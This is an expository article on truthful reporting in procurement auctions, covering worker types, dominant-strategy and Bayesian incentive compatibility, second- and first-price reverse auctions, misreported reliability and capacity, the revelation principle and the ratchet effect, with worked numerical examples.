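# Truthful reporting of capability in procurement auctions: incentive compatibility when workers can misreport their type

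## Procurement auctions, worker types and incentive compatibility

In a procurement auction, or reverse auction, one buyer takes offers from several sellers of work and pays the winners. Governments buy roads, weapons and public services this way, and firms buy many of their components. Public procurement averaged 12.9% of GDP across OECD countries in 2021, a figure that *At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026) cites to show how much the rules of such auctions matter. Buyers of computation also choose among competing sellers. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) mentions marketplaces where machines compete to produce short proofs that a computation is correct, and networks that recruit owners of graphics processors to answer queries to AI models.

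The sellers in these markets, called workers here whether they are people, firms or machines, know things about themselves that the buyer does not. These private facts make up a worker's type. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, define a type as the private input available to one participant and treat everything else about the situation as public. The buyer can ask each worker for its type, but the answer affects who gets the work and at what price, so a worker may do better by lying. An auction is incentive compatible when its rules make the honest answer the worker's best one.

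### What "capability" can mean

Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to a buyer, and worker A can attempt it at a cost of 40 and worker B at a cost of 70. If both are certain to finish, the buyer gets the same thing from either, so only cost matters in choosing between them. Hiring A creates 60 of value for the buyer and worker to divide, compared with 30 for B. Cost here is a pure cost type, meaning private information that affects the worker's expenses but not what the buyer receives.

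Now suppose that A finishes only half the time. A bears the cost of the attempt whether or not it succeeds, so hiring A creates 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 on average, and B is the better hire. A's probability of success is an outcome-affecting type because it halves what the buyer can expect to get without changing what A spends. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) describes a film company in this position that kept giving rendering jobs to a contractor with very low prices, then decided it also had to weigh each contractor's chance of completing the job.

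The distinction matters because the standard tools of auction theory fit cost types. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) study workers whose type is a pair, the cost of attempting a task and the probability of completing it. Even with a single task, they cannot apply the standard solution because, they explain, the buyer's value depends on the workers' actual types and not only on who gets the task. If the buyer hires an unreliable worker that claimed to be reliable, the task is still less likely to be completed.

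Quality usually falls on the outcome side too. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, gives the example of custom software, whose stability may stay uncertain until long after the parties sign the contract. In Zhang's model, a single private number $q$ is the seller's cost and also determines the product's value to the buyer. A seller that receives a transfer $t$ earns $t - q$, and the buyer gets $v(q) - t$. A seller's cost may therefore be low because its product is poor. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, call this adverse selection. An auction that selects the lowest-cost seller may then fail to select the best one.

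A worker's speed can matter to a buyer only through its effect on cost, or it can also matter directly. In the scheduling problem of Nisan and Ronen, a worker's type is the minimum time it needs for each task, and the time it spends is its cost. A buyer who can wait cares about that time only as a cost. *V3rified* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2024) considers a client who wants a solution as early as possible and in any case before a deadline. Each worker has a private cost and a private earliest completion time, and the client cares about both. The model assumes that workers with higher costs finish sooner, so the cheapest worker is also the slowest.

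The effect of misreporting capacity depends on whether the supplier overstates or understates it. *An Optimal Multi-Unit Combinatorial Procurement Auction with Single Minded Bidders* (2009) describes a supplier who can make 500 units but overstates its capacity and receives an order for 600, which leaves the buyer 100 short. Understating capacity changes only how the buyer divides the order and at what price.

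A worker's type includes only attributes that the worker knows and the buyer does not. *An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* (2015) considers a buyer who hires crowd workers to label data. The buyer elicits their costs and capacities by auction but learns each worker's quality from experience, so workers do not report their quality.

### Mechanisms and truthful reporting

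A mechanism is the set of rules the buyer announces in advance, specifying which messages the workers may send and how those messages determine task assignments and payments. In a direct mechanism, a worker's only message is a report of its type. A sealed-bid auction in which each worker states its cost is a direct mechanism, unlike several rounds of haggling. Much of the literature studies only direct mechanisms because of the revelation principle, a theorem about using them to reproduce the outcomes of other mechanisms.

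Write $t_i$ for the true type of worker $i$ and $\hat t_i$ for the type it reports, with $t_{-i}$ and $\hat t_{-i}$ for the types and reports of everybody else. The full list of reports $\hat t$ fixes the amount of work $x_i(\hat t)$ that worker $i$ gets (for an indivisible task, its chance of getting it) and the payment $p_i(\hat t)$. If a unit of work costs the worker $c_i$, its utility is

$$u_i(\hat t; t) = p_i(\hat t) - c_i\,x_i(\hat t).$$

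This utility is payment minus cost, and economists call it quasi-linear because money enters it one for one. The assignment and the payment depend on what the workers report, so a worker can change them by lying, but lying does not change the true cost $c_i$.

The most demanding standard of truthfulness is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, or DSIC. For every worker $i$, all true types $t$, every false report $\hat t_i$ and all reports $\hat t_{-i}$ by the others,

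$$u_i(t_i, \hat t_{-i}; t) \ge u_i(\hat t_i, \hat t_{-i}; t).$$

In a dominant-strategy incentive-compatible (DSIC) mechanism, a worker does at least as well by reporting its type truthfully as by misreporting it, whatever the other workers report, so it has no reason to study its rivals.

Truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium if the same inequality holds when the others are honest, whatever their types happen to be:

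$$u_i(t_i, t_{-i}; t) \ge u_i(\hat t_i, t_{-i}; t).$$

Gong and colleagues call a mechanism incentive compatible if a worker that expects the others to report their types truthfully would not want to misreport its own, even after learning all of theirs.

Bayesian incentive compatibility, or BIC, asks for less again. The types follow a known probability distribution, the others are honest, and truth has to be best only on average over the types they might have:

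$$\mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}}\big[u_i(t_i, t_{-i}; t)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{t_{-i}}\big[u_i(\hat t_i, t_{-i}; t)\big].$$

For a single item and a single private cost $c$, Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) depends on two functions of the worker's report, the expected payment $T$ and the probability of winning $P$. Truthful reporting is optimal when $T(c) - cP(c) \ge T(c') - cP(c')$ for every other cost $c'$ the worker could report, which is the form Zhang uses. A worker that was honest under BIC may regret it after seeing the other bids. The guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution of costs, and it no longer holds if the workers hold different beliefs about one another.

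In every DSIC mechanism, truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium, because honest reports are among those the other workers might send. Every ex post equilibrium is also a Bayesian equilibrium, because an inequality that holds for each list of types also holds on average. If each worker's utility doesn't depend on the other workers' true types, a mechanism in which truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium is also DSIC, because any report a rival could make is the honest report of some possible rival. Nisan proves a slightly more general version of this result in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*.

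That condition fails when tasks depend on one another. Suppose one worker can start only after another has finished. Whether the second worker incurs any cost depends on the first worker's actual reliability, so if the first lies about it, the second can do better by lying than by reporting truthfully. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can be simultaneously DSIC, efficient and safe for workers to join when tasks depend on one another in this way and the buyer's value for a set of tasks is not the sum of the individual tasks' values. They then build a mechanism that meets the ex post versions of these requirements.

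"Safe to join" is the condition of individual rationality, or IR:

$$u_i(t_i, \hat t_{-i}; t) \ge 0.$$

An honest worker does at least as well by taking part as by staying away. The formula gives the strong form of this condition, which covers every set of reports by the others. The Bayesian form requires only that the worker's average payoff over the others' types be non-negative. Where the work can fail, Porter and colleagues also average over the worker's own chance of failure, and they stress that an honest worker can still lose money after bad luck. Similarly, the buyer's expected value must cover what it pays.

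### The second-price reverse auction

The simplest DSIC mechanism for procurement goes back to William Vickrey, who proposed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* to set the price at the second-highest bid, or the second-lowest when the bidders are sellers. Each worker submits a sealed report of its cost. The buyer gives the task to the worker with the lowest report and pays that worker the amount of the second-lowest report. The other workers receive nothing.

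Return to the task worth 100, with both workers certain to finish. If A reports 40 and B reports 70, A wins, receives 70 and makes a profit of 30. B makes nothing. The buyer pays 70 for something worth 100 and is also 30 better off. Here is what happens when one of them reports something else and the other stays honest:

| Worker | Report | Result | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true cost 40) | 20 | wins | 70 | 30 |
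| A | 40, the truth | wins | 70 | 30 |
| A | 65 | wins | 70 | 30 |
| A | 80 | loses | 0 | 0 |
| B (true cost 70) | 30 | wins | 40 | −30 |
| B | 50 | loses | 0 | 0 |
| B | 70, the truth | loses | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90 | loses | 0 | 0 |

A cannot raise its payment by exaggerating its cost, because B's report sets the price. If A reports a cost above B's, it loses the job. B can win only by reporting a cost below 40, and it would then be paid 40 or less for a job that costs it 70.

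A worker can do no better than report its true cost $c$, whether or not its rivals report truthfully. Let $m$ be the lowest rival report. The worker wins and earns $m - c$ if it reports less than $m$, and earns zero if it reports more. If $c$ is below $m$, winning is profitable and a truthful report wins. If $c$ is above $m$, winning would mean a loss, which a truthful report avoids by losing the auction. If $c$ equals $m$, the worker earns zero whether it wins or loses. The worker therefore doesn't need to know $m$ to choose its best report. The same argument holds if the buyer refuses to pay more than 100, because the ceiling acts as another rival report of 100.

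The table also shows that a false report does not always hurt the worker. When B bids 70, A does as well by reporting 20 as by reporting its true cost of 40. But if B had bid 30, a report of 20 would have won A the task at a price of 30, for a loss of 10. For every false report, there is some rival bid that would leave the worker worse off than if it had reported truthfully, so the truth is the only report that is never worse than another. Nisan and Ronen call a mechanism with this property strongly truthful. By contrast, in the first-price auction, the most common format in public procurement, the winner is paid its own bid, so a worker that bids its true cost makes no profit.

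The same rule extends to many tasks if a worker's costs add up across tasks. In Nisan and Ronen's MinWork mechanism, workers report how long each task would take them, and each task goes to the fastest worker for a payment equal to the second-best time. This amounts to a separate second-price auction for every task, and it is strongly truthful. Even with honest reports, it may serve a buyer in a hurry badly, because it minimizes total working time rather than the time at which the last task finishes. If one worker needs 60 minutes for each of ten identical tasks and another needs 61, MinWork gives all ten to the first worker, which finishes after 600 minutes, while an even split would take 305. With $n$ workers, the last task can finish up to $n$ times as late as in the best schedule.

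The result is worse when a worker's type affects the outcome. Suppose again that A finishes only half the time, and that the buyer runs the second-price auction on cost alone and must pay whether or not the work succeeds. A wins and receives 70, but the buyer gets only 50 on average and so loses 20, even though both workers reported their costs truthfully. Asking the workers for their probability of success as well does not help by itself, because under these payment rules a worker loses nothing by overstating it.

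### What the argument assumes

The dominance argument assumes that each worker knows its own cost, which may be false when the length of a computation is unpredictable. Feige and Tennenholtz, in *Mechanism design with uncertain inputs (to err is human to forgive divine)*, study a scheduling problem with a common deadline. A truthful mechanism achieves the best possible result when players know how long their own jobs are, but if they are even slightly unsure, no mechanism can guarantee a constant fraction of the best result. Uncertainty also causes trouble when the job is equally hard for everyone and each worker can only estimate its difficulty. The winner is then likely to be whoever underestimated most, which is the procurement form of the winner's curse.

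The argument also assumes that workers maximise expected money. In the second-price auction with known costs, their attitudes to risk do not matter, because a truthful report earns at least as much as any other report against every possible set of rival bids. Attitudes to risk do matter once payment depends on whether the work succeeds. The argument does not cover a worker that cares about its rivals. If A reports 40, B loses whether it reports 70 or 41, so it could report 41 and cut A's payment by 29 without losing any money itself.

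This assumes that each worker acts alone and under one name. If B agrees to report 100, A receives 100 instead of 70, and the two have 30 more to share. Where anyone can join anonymously, a single worker may also pose as several. It gains nothing by doing so in the auction above, because an extra bid of its own can only lower the price it receives. But a worker can profit from posing as several when the buyer deliberately spreads the work over many workers. Garimidi and colleagues design a DSIC mechanism for this setting and report that it does not withstand false identities.

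Finally, the workers trust the buyer to follow the rules. In a sealed second-price auction, only the buyer sees all the bids. After opening A's bid of 40, the buyer could invent a rival bid of 41 and pay A 41 instead of 70, and A could not tell. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls a mechanism credible if the auctioneer has an incentive to follow the rules even when it could break them without any single bidder noticing. Among the optimal auctions it studies, the first-price auction is the only credible one with a single round of sealed bids.

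## Why a false report can raise a worker's expected reward

A worker that bids for a job cannot be sure of winning it, so it compares possible reports by the profit it expects from each. Write $P(r)$ for its chance of winning with report $r$, $R(r)$ for the average payment it receives when it wins, and $c$ for its true cost. Its expected utility is the chance of winning times the margin when it wins:

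$$U(r) = P(r)\,[R(r) - c].$$

If the buyer splits an order among several workers, the number of units a worker sells replaces $P(r)$, and payment and cost are per unit. In the second-price auction, only rival bids determine the winner's payment, so a worker's report affects only whether it wins. Under other rules, the report can also change the payment, and a false report raises the worker's expected reward when the gain in one factor outweighs the loss in the other.

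| False report | Chance or amount of work | Payment for that work | Who can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost too high | falls | rises if the winner receives its own bid | the buyer, through a higher price |
| Cost too low | rises | falls or stays the same | the worker itself, or a cheaper rival |
| Reliability too high | rises | stays the same or rises | the buyer, through failed work, and a better rival |
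| Reliability too low | falls | stays the same or falls | the worker itself |
| Capacity too high | rises | stays the same or falls | the buyer, through missing units |
| Capacity too low | falls | rises if a shortage raises the price | the buyer, through a higher price |

A worker who overstates cost or understates capacity gets a better price but less work, which limits how far the worker will misreport. Overstating reliability can bring more work without lowering the price, so a worker may have no reason to claim anything less than perfect reliability.

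### Overstating cost

In a first-price, or pay-as-bid, auction, the winner receives its own bid. *An Efficient and Truthful Pricing Mechanism for Team Formation in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two workers whose true costs are 1 and 5. The cheaper worker wins with a bid of 1 but makes no profit. If it bids 3, it still wins and makes a profit of 2. It could bid almost 5 if it knew its rival would bid 5, but it usually has to guess, and each increase in its bid raises the risk of losing the job.

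To see how far a worker should go, suppose that there are two workers, that each one's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the other's, and that the buyer accepts no bid above 1. Both workers care only about expected profit, and both use the same increasing rule $b(c)$ to turn a cost into a bid. A worker with cost $c$ that bids as if its cost were $z$ wins when its rival's cost is above $z$, which happens with probability $1-z$. It therefore expects

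$$(b(z) - c)(1 - z).$$

The rule is an equilibrium if $z = c$ is the best choice for every $c$. Setting the derivative with respect to $z$ to zero at $z = c$ gives

$$b'(c)(1-c) - b(c) + c = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d}{dc}\big[(1-c)\,b(c)\big] = -c.$$

Since no bid exceeds 1, the product $(1-c)b(c)$ falls to zero as $c$ approaches 1. Integrating from $c$ to 1 then gives

$$(1-c)\,b(c) = \int_c^1 t\,dt = \frac{1-c^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(c) = \frac{1+c}{2}.$$

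Each worker bids halfway between its cost and the ceiling. Under this rule, the derivative of expected profit is $c - z$, which is positive when $z < c$ and negative when $z > c$, so expected profit is highest at $z = c$. The lowest bid the rule produces is ½, which already wins for certain, so a lower bid would only reduce the worker's pay.

The same answer follows from the ordinary first-price auction, where buyers compete for an item. In *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove that two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] are in equilibrium when each bids half its value. Palazzotto and Cristi convert a procurement auction into a first-price auction by subtracting every cost and every bid from the top of the range, which is 1 here. A cost of $c$ becomes a value of $1-c$, so the equilibrium bid in the converted auction is $(1-c)/2$. Subtracting this from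 1 gives the procurement bid, $(1+c)/2$.

A worker with a cost of 0.4 faces these choices when its rival follows the rule:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Margin | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, the truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Because the workers exaggerate their costs, the buyer pays 2/3 on average, while the lower of the two costs averages only 1/3. But the buyer would pay the same on average in a second-price auction where both workers told the truth, because the price would be the higher of the two costs, which also averages 2/3. The worker with the lower cost still gets the job, since both exaggerate by the same rule and the one with the lower cost bids less. The exaggeration shrinks as more workers compete. With $n$ workers the equilibrium bid is $c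 + (1-c)/n$, so a worker with a cost of 0.4 and nine rivals bids 0.46.

These results depend on the workers being alike. *Procurement Auctions with Capacity Constrained Suppliers* solves the pay-as-bid auction for two suppliers whose costs are uniformly distributed but whose capacities may differ. When the capacities differ, the suppliers bid by different rules, some of the business goes to the higher-cost supplier, and the buyer expects to pay more than in an open auction with a falling price.

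Without the ceiling on bids, the integration leaves an arbitrary constant, and $b(c) = (1+c)/2 + K/(1-c)$ is an equilibrium for every $K \ge 0$. Each worker's expected profit rises by $K$, all of it paid by the buyer. The cheaper worker still wins in these equilibria, but Palazzotto and Cristi construct others in which it often loses. For example, suppose workers A and B from the second-price example, with costs of 40 and 70, know each other's costs and both bid at random above 1,000. B spreads its bids so that, as A bids higher, A's chance of winning falls just fast enough to keep A's expected profit at 960. A holds B's expected profit constant in the same way, so neither can gain by changing its bid. As the floor rises from 1,000, the cost difference of 30 matters less, and each worker's chance of winning approaches one half. The average cost of doing the work therefore approaches 55, compared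 with 40 if A always won.

A buyer who values the task at 100 would refuse such bids. If the buyer limits bids to the range of costs, here 40 to 70, the bound that Palazzotto and Cristi prove for independent private costs implies that the winner's average cost is within about 10% of the lowest possible.

Under pay-as-bid, understating cost is usually a mistake, since a worker that wins with a bid below its cost loses money. Understating cost can still make sense if the worker expects to recover the loss later. Palazzotto and Cristi mention that low winning bids can come with poor performance and costly renegotiation.

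### Overstating reliability

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, consider a buyer who wants an object carried across a network and can choose among several parallel links, each with a different owner. Carrying the object costs the owners nothing, but it may get lost. The buyer asks each owner for its probability of success, picks the owner who reports the highest one, and pays that owner a fixed prize if the object arrives.

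Rewarding success looks like a sensible way to get honest answers, but a worker with true probability $p$ that declares $q$ expects $P(q)\,p\,F$, where $F$ is the prize. The declaration affects only the chance of selection, so every owner declares 1. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the buyer, the prize is 20, and the two workers succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5:

| Declarations | Who does the work | Weak worker expects | Strong worker expects | Buyer expects |
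|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9, the truth | strong | 0 | 18 | 72 |
| weak declares 1, strong 0.9 | weak | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| both declare 1 | either, by coin toss | 5 | 9 | 56 |

The weak worker gains 10 by lying, while the buyer loses 32 and the strong worker loses 18. The strong worker must then also lie to have any chance of the job, and when both declare 1, the buyer learns nothing from their reports.

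A cost of attempting the task can deter the weak worker. If an attempt costs 12, the weak worker expects to lose 2 by winning and stays away, while the strong worker still expects a profit of 6. The weak worker stays away because of the size of the prize, not because of what either worker declares. A prize of 30 would bring the weak worker back, so the buyer would already need to know a good deal about the workers to set the prize well.

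The problem gets worse if the payment itself rises with the declared probability. The film company in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* values a finished rendering job at 300 and has three contractors to choose from:

| Contractor | Cost | Probability of success | Expected value of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Y | 150 | 0.9 | 120 |
| Z | 200 | 1 | 100 |

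The company adapts the second-price auction to expected values. It hires the contractor with the highest declared expected value and pays that contractor 300 times its declared probability, minus the next-highest declared expected value, whether or not the job succeeds. If everyone is honest, Y wins, receives 270 − 100 = 170 and makes a profit of 20. The company is 100 better off on average. If X declares a probability of 1, it wins instead and receives 300 − 120 = 180, for a profit of 80. The company then loses 30 on average, because it pays 180 for a job worth 150 on average.

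Y has a reason to lie even when it would win by reporting honestly. Declaring 1 instead of 0.9 raises its payment from 170 to 200. The right contractor still does the work, but the company pays 30 more.

Porter and colleagues attribute the incentive to misreport to payments that never fall below zero. When attempts are free, a worker that would otherwise lose the job risks nothing by overstating its ability, so the remedy has to include a charge for failure. A worker has the same incentive to overstate how early it can finish if there is no penalty for finishing late.

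Sellers of computation have similar opportunities to misreport. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) design an auction in which providers of language models compete to answer each query. They warn that a provider could declare a success probability of 1 if its pay depended on the declaration. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that customers who rent graphics processors in the cloud have to trust the provider about which class of machine they are using. By contrast, Liu and colleagues assume that crowd workers can misreport only their costs, because platforms can check their skills by testing them or consulting their work history.

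Some false claims about reliability do no harm. In the auction that Chen and colleagues propose, a provider's declarations matter only through its score, which is the task's value times the declared probability of success, minus the declared cost. For a task worth 100, a provider with a probability of 0.8 and a cost of 20 scores 60. If it declares 0.9 and 30 instead, it still scores 60, so neither its chance of winning nor its payment changes.

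A seller can also raise its margin after winning by misreporting the work it did. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) examines language-model providers that charge by the token, the unit of text a model processes. Only the provider reports how its output divides into tokens, and the study gives an algorithm that lets it overcharge substantially without arousing suspicion. Charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport this division.

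### Understating capacity

A worker can profit by understating its capacity. In *An Optimal Multi-Unit Combinatorial Procurement Auction with Single Minded Bidders*, Gujar and Narahari describe a buyer who needs 1,000 units and has four suppliers. The buyer orders from the cheapest supplier first, then the next cheapest, until the order is full. Every supplier that sells anything receives the same price per unit, equal to the cost of the cheapest supplier that sells nothing. The table compares the outcome when all suppliers report honestly with the outcome when supplier S4 reports a capacity of 490 instead of 500.

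| Supplier | Unit cost | True capacity | Units sold, all honest | Profit at a price of 10 | Units sold after S4's lie | Profit at a price of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 6 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 490 | 2,940 |
| S2 | 8 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| S1 | 10 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| S3 | 12 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When everyone is honest, S4 and S2 fill the order exactly, and S1, the cheapest supplier left out, sets the price at 10. If S4 withholds ten units, the buyer must order them from S1. S3 is then the cheapest supplier left out, so the price of all 1,000 units rises to 12. S4's payment rises from 5,000 to 5,880 even though it makes ten fewer units.

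The buyer's bill rises from 10,000 to 12,000. Of the extra 2,000, S4 gets 940 and S1 gets 20. S2, which reported honestly, gets 1,000, more than S4 gets by lying. The remaining 40 is wasted because S1 makes ten units for 10 each, when S4 could have made them for 6 each.

S4 could withhold just one unit and earn 2,994, and any declaration from 334 to 499 earns more than the truthful one. But S4 has to know enough about its rivals to judge how its declaration will affect the price. If the order were for 950 units and S4 withheld ten, S2 would have 50 units to spare and could cover them. The price would stay at 10, and S4's profit would drop from 2,000 to 1,960. S4 would have to withhold at least 51 units to bring in S1, and withholding exactly 51 would earn it 2,694.

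With an order of 950, understating cost can also raise profit. If S2 reports its true cost of 8, it sells 450 units for a profit of 900. If it reports a cost of 5, it moves ahead of S4 and sells 500 units at the same price of 10, for a profit of 1,000. The buyer pays no more. S4 loses 200 in profit, of which 100 goes to S2 and 100 covers the extra cost of making 50 units at 8 each instead of 6.

A supplier can gain by understating its capacity even if it isn't the cheapest. In an example from *Profit Maximizing Prior-free Multi-unit Procurement Auctions with Capacitated Sellers* (Ray, Mandal and Narahari, 2015), the second-cheapest seller raises its profit from 200 to 360 by declaring 90 units instead of 100. The buyer resells 200 units at 15 each, and its profit falls from 1,000 to 600.

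Competing buyers can use the same tactic, giving up part of what they want so that they can get the rest at a lower price. In *Uniform price auction with quantity constraints*, Yoon (2024) shows that when no bidder is large enough to take the whole supply, a low price is the only possible equilibrium outcome. The four-supplier example is the sellers' version of this case, where no supplier can fill the order alone and the price ends up too high.

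S4 gains nothing by overstating its capacity in the example. If it claims 600 units, the price stays at 10, so it earns at most its honest profit on the 500 units it can deliver. If it claims 1,000, it wins the entire order, but S2 becomes the cheapest supplier left out and the price falls to 8. S4 then makes 1,000 on the units it can deliver, half its honest profit, and fails to deliver the other 500. Ray and colleagues rule out such claims by assuming a heavy penalty for failing to deliver. That penalty doesn't deter a supplier from understating its capacity, because the supplier can still deliver everything it promised. The auction therefore has to make declaring more capacity at least as profitable as declaring less.

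## The revelation principle: statement, proof and limits

According to the revelation principle, if certain conditions hold, a direct mechanism in which workers report their types truthfully can produce any outcome that their equilibrium behaviour produces under another set of rules. A buyer then can't achieve any new outcomes by accepting that workers will exaggerate and designing the auction around it, even with several rounds or messages that are not types.

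### Two versions of the theorem

In any mechanism, each worker $i$ sends a message $m_i$. The list of all messages $m$ determines the work $x_i(m)$ and the payment $p_i(m)$. A strategy $s_i$ gives a message $s_i(t_i)$ for every type $t_i$ the worker might have. In the first-price auction, for example, the message is a bid and the strategy is the rule that turns a cost into a bid.

In the dominant-strategy version of the principle, if every worker in a mechanism has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then a DSIC direct mechanism exists with the same assignment and payments for every list of types. In the Bayesian version, if each worker's strategy is best on average, given a known distribution of types and the others' strategies, then the corresponding direct mechanism is BIC.

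The dominant-strategy version of the revelation principle goes back to a theorem about voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, showed that in every significant voting system without an element of chance, a voter can sometimes gain by misstating preferences. He derived this from a more general result that only a trivial game can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences. In *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides, Vlek writes out the step relevant to the revelation principle, which turns a game into a voting scheme by passing each voter's stated preferences through that voter's dominant strategy. Gibbard's result does not rule out truthful auctions, because it assumes that voters may have any preferences, while workers in an auction all prefer more money to less. Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin extended the principle to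 Bayesian equilibrium in 1979, as did Roger Myerson in a separate paper the same year.

### The proof

In the direct mechanism, each worker $i$ reports a type $\hat t_i$. The buyer computes the message $s_i(\hat t_i)$ that worker $i$ would have sent under the old rules if they had this type, then applies the old rules to all the messages. Worker $i$ gets the work $x_i(s_1(\hat t_1), \dots, s_n(\hat t_n))$ and the corresponding payment.

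Suppose that $s_i$ was a dominant strategy. Then for every message $m_i'$ and all messages $m_{-i}$ from the others,

$$p_i(s_i(t_i), m_{-i}) - c_i\,x_i(s_i(t_i), m_{-i}) \;\ge\; p_i(m_i', m_{-i}) - c_i\,x_i(m_i', m_{-i}).$$

This inequality holds for every message, so we can set $m_i' = s_i(\hat t_i)$, the message worker $i$ would send if its type were $\hat t_i$, and $m_{-i} = s_{-i}(\hat t_{-i})$. The left side is then what worker $i$ earns in the new mechanism by reporting its true type, and the right side is what it earns by reporting $\hat t_i$, so the inequality is now the definition of DSIC.

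A worker that lies to the new mechanism only causes the buyer to submit a message that the worker could have submitted itself under the old rules. If the lie increased the worker's payoff, sending that message under the old rules would have increased it too, and $s_i$ would not have been the worker's best strategy.

The Bayesian version assumes that the other workers report honestly and averages both sides over their types. The buyer then submits the messages they would have sent themselves, drawing them with the same probabilities if a strategy involves chance. An honest worker earns what it earned in the old equilibrium, so if it was willing to take part before, it still is.

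Nisan derives the ex post version by first deleting every message that no type sends in equilibrium. The equilibrium strategies are then dominant, so the proof above applies.

The new mechanism also gives workers fewer ways to deviate. Under the old rules, a worker could send any message, but now it can only make the buyer send messages that some type would have chosen. This makes truth-telling easier to sustain, although the excluded messages matter when a mechanism has more than one equilibrium.

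### The first-price auction in direct form

In the two-worker first-price auction with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, each worker bids $(1+c)/2$. The direct version asks for costs, gives the job to the worker with the lower report $r$, and pays that worker $(1+r)/2$. If the rival is honest, a report of $r$ wins with probability $1-r$, so a worker with cost $c$ expects

$$U(r) = (1-r)\left(\frac{1+r}{2} - c\right) = \frac{1-r^2}{2} - c\,(1-r).$$

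This equals the worker's expected profit in the ordinary auction if it bids as though its cost were $r$. The derivative, $U'(r) = c - r$, changes from positive to negative at $r = c$, so the worker does best by reporting truthfully. A worker with a cost of 0.4 still receives 0.7 if it wins and still expects a profit of 0.18. It now reports 0.4, and the buyer adds the 0.3 margin that the worker used to include in its bid.

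The direct version is BIC but not DSIC. If the worker knew that its rival would report 0.9, it could report 0.89 and receive 0.945 instead of the 0.7 it would receive for reporting truthfully. The first-price auction has no dominant strategies, so the principle cannot yield a DSIC version of it.

### What the principle leaves unchanged

The revelation principle does not make an existing auction truthful. If a buyer relabels the bid form "true cost" but still pays winners their own bids, bidders will exaggerate their costs as much as before. The payment rule must also change. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) makes this point about reports that are scored for accuracy and also influence whether the recipient grants approval. In that setting, people inflate their reports in equilibrium. A direct mechanism can reproduce the outcome with honest reports, but it has to charge for approval,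 which the original rules do not do. Without that charge, the only truthful rules are those that ignore the report.

The buyer does not save money either. The direct first-price auction pays the winner what it would have bid, so the average payment is still 2/3.

The direct version of a mechanism also reproduces its bad equilibria. In the earlier example, a buyer paid a prize of 20 for carrying an object across a network, both owners declared a success probability of 1, and a coin toss decided who got the job. In the direct version, the owners report their true probabilities, but the buyer treats every report as a 1 and tosses the coin again. The owners lose nothing by being honest, because their reports have no effect. The buyer still expects 56, but would expect 72 from hiring the stronger owner.

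The revelation principle narrows the designer's search, because if no truthful direct mechanism reaches a goal, no other mechanism reaches it in equilibrium. For one job and a private cost $c$, the designer can ignore bidding formats and choose only two functions, the probability of winning $P(c)$ and the expected payment $T(c)$, subject to the participation and BIC conditions. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, describes this change from searching over all mechanisms and all their equilibria to optimising under constraints as the starting point of most research in the field. The best auction in practice may still be indirect. Nisan points out that bidding in several rounds can greatly reduce how much the participants have to communicate or compute.

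### When the buyer cannot commit

In the coin-toss example, the buyer learns which owner is stronger but has promised not to use the information. If the owners suspect that the buyer will use it, the weaker one again has a reason to lie. The proof assumes that the buyer applies the announced rules and does nothing else with the reports.

Buyers who return to the same worker find this hard to promise. Suppose one worker's cost is either 40 or 70 and the buyer needs the same job done this year and next. The buyer can commit to this year's prices, but it will set next year's price equal to the cost it infers from this year's report. Let $p_{40}$ and $p_{70}$ be this year's payments for the two reports. A worker with a cost of 40 that reports 70 will earn 30 next year, so it will report truthfully only if $p_{40} \ge p_{70} + 30$. But a worker with a cost of 70 could then report 40, collect the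 higher payment and turn down next year's offer. To prevent that, the buyer needs $p_{70} \ge p_{40}$. The two conditions conflict, so the buyer can separate the two kinds of worker only by giving no work this year to a worker that reports 70.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies a two-period relationship in which the buyer revises the contract after observing first-period performance. In this model, no first-period scheme leads workers of every ability to reveal it, and many workers of different ability behave alike.

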